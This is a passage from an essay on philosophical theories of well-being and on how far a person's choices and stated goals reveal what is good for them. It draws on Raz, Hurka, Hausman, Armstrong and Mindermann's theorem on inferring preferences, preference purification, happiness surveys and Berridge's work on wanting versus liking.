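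Woodard describes several versions. Joseph Raz holds that well-being consists in successfully pursuing worthwhile goals, so a person gains nothing from achieving a worthless goal or from having others achieve a worthwhile one for her. According to Richard Kraut, a good life requires a person to love something worth loving and to be related to it in the right way. He imagines a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. Kraut thinks satisfying this desire does the man no good at all. Robert Adams takes well-being to be the enjoyment of what is excellent. The enjoyment can come later, as when a woman who was cold and anxious while swimming the English Channel savours the achievement.

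All these versions require both halves for a benefit, which makes them what Hurka calls *radical* theories. A *moderate* hybrid gives each half some value by itself and more when they are both present. The table applies the theories to someone who loves a worthless activity and to someone unmoved by something that may be worthwhile, assuming that the knowledge in Henry's textbook is worth having.

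| Theory | The mathematician enjoys counting grass | Henry is unmoved by his knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual-desire theory | Benefit | No benefit |
| A list with knowledge but not pleasure | No benefit | Benefit |
| Fletcher's list | Benefit, from the pleasure | Depends on whether his success counts as an achievement |
| Radical hybrid | No benefit | No benefit |
| Moderate hybrid | Small benefit | Small benefit |

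A radical hybrid gives the answer most people probably want about Henry, but it is less convincing about the mathematician, who is enjoying herself. Brad Hooker makes a similar objection to Raz with the example of Ajay, who discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed while his pursuit of worthwhile goals stays the same. Surely the drink makes Ajay's life a little better. A radical hybrid theorist can deny this, but few people would unless they were already committed to the theory. The moderate hybrid implies that Ajay benefits from the drink, but it also implies that Henry gains a little from his insects.

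Hurka questions whether hybrids combine the two views. A woman who reads poetry without enjoying it while she enjoys a piece of chocolate has a worthwhile activity and a pleasure at the same time, but she gets no special benefit from the combination. For that, she would have to enjoy the poetry itself. Hurka argues that such a pleasure matters because it fits its object, and whether it fits doesn't depend on what she wants. The pleasure half of the hybrid is therefore objective too.

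A simple list of goods that includes fitting enjoyment can give the same answer as a special rule about combinations. Suppose reading the poetry unmoved is worth 2, the pleasure of the chocolate is worth 3, and reading the poetry with enjoyment is worth 9. Since 2 + 3 is only 5, the enjoyed reading seems to be worth more than its parts. But if enjoying the poetry is itself worth 7 because the enjoyment fits its object, the parts add up to 9.

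Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, distinguish the two kinds of theory in a similar way. They count a theory as subjective to the extent that it lets attitudes contribute to well-being even when nothing about their objects warrants them. By this standard, a view on which people benefit only from wanting what is worth wanting includes almost nothing of the desire theorist's view. Ajay's drink is a better example of what the desire theorist has in mind, because disliking its taste isn't a mistake. A theory that does justice to both sides probably needs to let some likings count without any warrant, as Sobel's sensible objectivist does with ice cream. Bronski (2025), in *Pessimism, Well-Being, and the Goodness of Lives*, also defends a theory on which both subjective and objective goods make life worth living.

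### Mistakes about ends

If some things are good for people whatever they want, a terminal preference can be mistaken in itself, and reflection can correct it. The mathematician might come to see that counting grass was never worth spending a life on. Samantha might notice that her theory of art is silly and begin to care about her poems. In both cases, reflection would bring an attitude into line with something that doesn't depend on it, somewhat as it does with beliefs. This view also distinguishes the music student from the recruit to a cult, which Callard's account of aspiration did not, because there is something in the music to appreciate and there may be nothing in the cult.

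How much a person gains by correcting a preference depends on the theory. On Arneson's view, Samantha already benefits from her poem, and valuing it would add only a well-founded sense of accomplishment. On a radical hybrid theory, she doesn't benefit until she cares about the poem. The hybrid theorist therefore has more reason than the pure objectivist to want people to revise their ends, and more reason to doubt that forcing good things on them would help.

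Correcting a person's wants need not go against what they wanted. Raz describes a woman, Jane, who goes to art school because she believes it is worthwhile, and who would not want to go if it were worthless. If many terminal preferences are conditional in this way, people who abandon a worthless end are doing what they wanted all along, and the argument that a rational agent would protect its goals doesn't apply to them. But if someone just likes counting grass and doesn't care whether it's worthwhile, her preference isn't conditional in this way. An objective-list theorist would still say she is making a mistake, but it might be impossible to persuade her.

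Objective lists are compatible with many different preferences. All four lists in the table can include both playing the piano and painting, whether as achievement, enjoyment or aesthetic experience. Ana may do better at one than the other, but she isn't mistaken to want either for its own sake, and if she switches from the piano to painting, she needn't be correcting a mistake.

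## How well do choices and stated goals show what is good for someone?

Suppose Ana's brother wants to pay for something that would make her life go better. Even if he knew which theory of well-being was true, he would still have to find out how it applies to her. He can watch what she does and listen to what she says. To get from there to her good, he has to take three steps, each of which needs an assumption:

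| Step | What he has to assume |
|---|---|
| From what Ana does to what she prefers | He knows what she believes and how well she turns her wants into choices |
| From what she prefers to what she wants for its own sake | She would still want it if it led to nothing else |
| From what she wants for its own sake to what is good for her | Wanting things makes them good for her, or she tends to want what is good for her |

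If he is 80 percent sure of each step, given the steps before it, he can be only about 51 percent sure that all three are right, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Ana faces a similar problem when she decides what would be good for herself, although she can also draw on her memories and feelings.

### From behaviour to preference

The *revealed preference* approach holds that a person's choices show what she prefers, and that getting what she prefers makes her better off. If so, economists can measure welfare by watching what people choose. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, calls this the received view and suspects that convenience is its only attraction. He borrows an example from Daniel Hausman in which Jill would rather have wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Someone who saw only what she drank might conclude that she likes water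 better.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose Ana turns down a free ticket to a piano recital. Let an evening at home be worth 0 to her, a bad recital −5 and a good recital *g*, and let *p* be the probability she gives to the recital being good. The expected value of going is *pg* − 5(1 − *p*), so it makes sense for her to go only if this is above 0. Her refusal fits all of these explanations:

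| *g* | *p* | Expected value of going | Why she stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | −2 | She loves good recitals but expects a bad one |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.8 | She expects a good recital but wouldn't enjoy it much |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.5 | She would love it, but she turns down invitations out of habit |

Her brother could find out how much she likes recitals by offering her more tickets. If a good recital is worth 10 to her, she should accept whenever she thinks the chance of a good one is above a third. If it is worth only 2, she should accept only when she thinks the chance is above about 71 percent. But this works only if he knows how likely she thinks a good recital is and she acts sensibly on that belief. If she refuses out of habit, he learns little about her tastes.

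Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without some assumption about a person's errors, no amount of watching will reveal her preferences. They are interested in machines that learn what people want by observing them, but the result applies to any observer. They divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it. A *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, complete with biases and mistakes. Her *policy* π is what she would do in every situation, and a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π. The theorem is:

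> For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Behaviour alone can't show what someone wants, because a decision process could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wanted. For example, if Ana practises the piano every day, her behaviour is consistent with her hating the piano and having a decision process that would make her practise daily no matter what she wanted.

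Nobody would believe this about Ana, and the natural reply is that we should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. By this measure, some absurd explanations of Ana's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces the behaviour.
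- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid whatever she does at every moment, and always fails.

A program can build each of these from a description of her behaviour with a few extra instructions. A sensible explanation also has to include the details of her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number can change what she will pay for a bottle of wine. Every sensible explanation also has an about equally simple mirror image. If we reverse all her wants and give her a planner that always pursues the opposite of what she wants, her behaviour will be the same.

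The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is less certain than the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann support it with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. Even without this claim, the mirror images show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether Ana loves or hates the piano.

People nevertheless read one another's wants fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Asking Ana what she wants doesn't remove the need for these assumptions, because her answers are also behaviour to interpret, and people's reports of their own values can shift with the order of the questions. Her brother can safely assume that someone who practises every day doesn't hate the piano. The problem is more serious when people disagree about the assumptions, as with a man who says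 he wants to save money and never does. His spending may show what he really wants, or it may be a mistake.

Some preferences may never show up in choices. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of Norma, who has to divide some money. She would most like a third party to give her all of it, but when she divides it herself, she feels responsible for the result and splits it equally. If she can hand the decision to someone who will give her everything, she feels responsible for that choice too, so she keeps the decision and splits the money equally. An observer who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that an equal split was best for her. The paper recommends combining choices with people's own reports of their well-being.

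### From preference to terminal preference

Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, recommends a version of Aristotle's test for discovering what we value for its own sake. We imagine the thing without any of its effects and see whether we still value it. Money fails this test, because few people would care about having banknotes if hyperinflation meant they could buy nothing. A wonderful experience passes the test, because someone who had just had one would be puzzled if a friend asked what she had got out of it.

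The test matters because people can spend years on something that no longer gives them what they wanted from it. Greenberg describes someone who takes a highly paid job in finance because he associates money with being free to run his own life. After thirty years of very hard work, he realizes that the job has left him without that freedom. A helper who looked only at his choice of career might have tried to find him an even better-paid job.

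Another method is to keep asking why. In a conversation from Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), Jordan plays the violin to express emotions, expresses emotions to feel connected and find release, and values those things for happiness and inner peace. Jordan can't give a further reason for valuing happiness and peace, so these count as intrinsic values. But Jordan could have a further reason to play and also want to play for its own sake, and people who are repeatedly asked "why?" will usually come up with a reason. It would be better to ask whether Jordan would still want to play if playing brought no peace.

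Greenberg doesn't believe some of the reasons people give for what they do, such as building friendships to improve the world or having fun to avoid burning out. He suspects that these people have several intrinsic values and are trying to explain them all in terms of the one or two that their friends approve of or that fit their philosophy.

It is also hard to imagine a thing without its effects. Someone might remember that she can't spend a pile of gold coins but still picture making them into a statue of herself, and wrongly conclude that she values gold for its own sake. People can also mistake a pleasant feeling for a terminal preference. You may love watching kittens play with yarn without wanting more kittens to play with yarn where nobody can see them. And some effects are hard to separate from the thing itself. If Ana imagines playing the piano without sound, she is no longer imagining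 what she wants to do.

Comparing two situations can avoid this difficulty. Greenberg imagines a world in which everyone has 30 units of happiness because a machine convinces them that they are winning the Nobel Prize every second. In another world, everyone has 29.9 units and mostly true beliefs. Someone who prefers the second world apparently wants something besides happiness. She may want true beliefs for their own sake, though she may also be worried about the machine breaking down.

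Greenberg asked people which of 60 possible intrinsic values they held. In his American sample, 74 percent chose "I feel happy", 69 percent "people I know feel happy" and 62 percent "people trust me". He tried to screen out people who had misunderstood the question, but still advises treating the results with great caution. The figure for trust is especially doubtful, because being trusted is so useful that few people can have imagined it without its benefits.

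### Preferences as evidence

Suppose Ana's brother is now confident that she wants to play the piano well for its own sake. An actual-desire theorist would say he has found something good for her. Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that preferences are evidence of welfare, which would mean he has found at most a sign of what is good for her. Hausman (2012) adds in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that when people's preferences are not good evidence of their welfare, there is little reason to satisfy them.

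*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) quotes Hausman's view that preferences must be "self-interested, well-informed, and undistorted" for economists to rely on them. Sources of distortion include overconfidence, inertia, short-sightedness, conformity and addiction.

"Self-interested" is hard to define here. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. Jill prefers water in this sense, because her promise counts too. A preference might be self-interested if the person ranks the options by how good she expects them to be for her. Her preference would then be evidence of her own good because it expresses her opinion about it, and it would be only as reliable as that opinion. But many terminal preferences don't meet this condition. Ana plays the piano for the sake of the music,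 without thinking about whether it benefits her, so her love of the piano would not count as evidence that playing is good for her.

Counting every preference about her own life would include the piano, but the filters meant to pick out such preferences face the counterexamples described earlier. Fanciullo instead uses the two senses of "desire", connecting welfare with what genuinely attracts a person and choice with whatever moves her to act. This gives a sensible answer about Jill, who is attracted to the wine and drinks water only out of duty. It helps less with Ana's glacier, because the thought of its survival also attracts her.

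Even with an agreed definition, Sarch's doubt about the reliability of self-interested preferences would remain. It can be hard to tell whether a preference reflects knowledge or distortion. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier lives and physically healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. Each group may have known from experience how valuable its own advantage was, or people may favour what they are used to, in which case their choices are weaker evidence of what would be good for them.

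### Preferences without mistakes

Many economists respond to distorted choices by trying to work out what people would have chosen without the distortion. They call these underlying wants *latent preferences*, and Hausman calls the method *preference purification*. Its best-known supporters, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, describe a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. They recommend arranging the food to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which means giving people what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The proposal resembles the informed-desire theory, but it corrects lapses of attention and willpower as well as ignorance.

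The method works well when everyone agrees on what would be a mistake. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, it is reasonable to assume she wanted to pay less. But in one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

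Infante and colleagues argue that there may be no latent preference to find. They imagine Joe, who takes cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but also perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. SuperReasoner knows everything about how the cake would taste and how the fruit would affect his health.
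2. These facts may not settle which is better for him, all things considered.
3. He still feels inclined, as Joe does, to take whatever is at the front.
4. If neither option is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following this inclination.
5. So a person who makes no mistakes may also choose differently when the display changes.

If rationality required SuperReasoner to have a fixed preference, he would have to invent one, and there is no reason to think Joe had that preference all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification relies on a dubious picture of a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

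Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's claims that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should aim to help people choose, not to satisfy such preferences. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, which separates structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) from procedural rationality (how she reasons). Purified preferences could then be a coherent version of the ones she has, with no inner agent to produce them. This makes the idea less mysterious, but a coherent person could value the mug at either price.

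The cafeteria argument shows that some latent preferences may not exist, but many others still could. Ana might choose piano lessons over a cruise however anyone described the options. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest relying on choices that stay the same when the presentation changes, and accepting that the others are ambiguous. That seems the best policy for Ana's brother too. But he would still need to check whose good a stable preference serves because, as Fanciullo points out, a perfectly rational person may prefer to suffer some harm in someone else's place.

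### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

Researchers can at least compare what people say they would choose with what they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people, drawn from patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

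The two answers matched 83 percent of the time, but the mismatches followed a pattern. The table gives some of the results in percent. The student figures leave out students who expected no difference in happiness, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Options | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
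|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (Denver) | 87 | 12 | 1 |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 75 | 23 | 1 |
| Following an interest or a practical career (students) | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| A better education or a better social life (students) | 75 | 3 | 22 |
| An apple or an orange (students) | 95 | 3 | 2 |

Among the students, expected happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices. Eleven other aspects of life accounted for 21 percent without happiness, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41 percent. Of the eleven, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. So if Ana's brother knows what she thinks will make her happier, he can usually predict what she will choose, though less reliably when the choice is about her career.

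A hedonist could say that the 35 percent who would give up an interesting path for a practical one are choosing badly, or sacrificing themselves for their families. A desire theorist could say that they want things besides happiness and that getting those things is good for them too. The survey can't show which view is right. Its respondents also considered imaginary choices and predicted their happiness, rather than making real choices and reporting how they felt afterwards. Asking the same person about both may have exaggerated the mismatch. The share of people favouring an option differed between the two questions by 10.8 percentage points on average when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when separate groups answered them.

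Later surveys suggest that people care about many things besides happiness. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between combinations of aspects of life, and found that they gave high weight to family, health, security, values and freedoms as well as to happiness. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected more than half a million choices covering 126 aspects, and found that people valued their family's well-being, financial security and health most. But these choices don't separate terminal preferences from instrumental ones. For example, people probably want financial security mostly for what it protects.

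### Wanting things without enjoying them

People can also be wrong about what they will enjoy. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson use the term "miswanting" for wanting something that you won't like when you get it. In one of Gilbert's experiments, students on a photography course liked a print less if they could still exchange it than if their choice was final. Yet most students in another group preferred a course that would let them change their minds.

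*Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* quotes Wilson and Gilbert's complaint that most early research measured people's predictions but not their actual feelings. The study uses a large German survey to compare the life satisfaction people expected with what they later reported. Hannes Schwandt had found in the same survey that young adults tended to expect too much satisfaction and older people too little.

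Choosing money that brings less happiness than expected isn't necessarily a mistake, because some people apparently want money for other reasons. In all seven of Benjamin and colleagues' scenarios that involved more money, people favoured the money more when they said what they would choose than when they said what would make them happier. *Ecological Engineering* takes people's strong preference for income as evidence that they expect money to make them happier, and argues that it makes less difference than they think. But some of that preference may come from these other reasons and not from a wrong prediction about happiness.

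The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that, even in rats, wanting can change without liking changing too. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of the brain stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But when they taste sugar, they still lick their lips as other rats do. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food without showing more signs of liking it. Berridge and Terry Robinson think something similar happens in addiction, where drugs make the brain's wanting system more sensitive, so people can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

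Berridge's "wanting" is a pull towards a reward, often set off by a sight or smell. It can conflict with what a person would say she wants, so it differs from a terminal preference. But it can produce the same behaviour, which makes repeated effort weaker evidence of a person's good than it seems. If Ana's brother sees her return to the keyboard every evening, he should also notice whether she enjoys it. He could offer her a month of lessons before paying for a year, then ask whether she wants to continue. If she enjoyed them and wants more, he has good evidence that more lessons would be good for her, whether her good depends on pleasure or on getting what she wants. If she wants to continue but was miserable at every lesson, he must decide how much enjoyment matters before he can judge what would be best for her.
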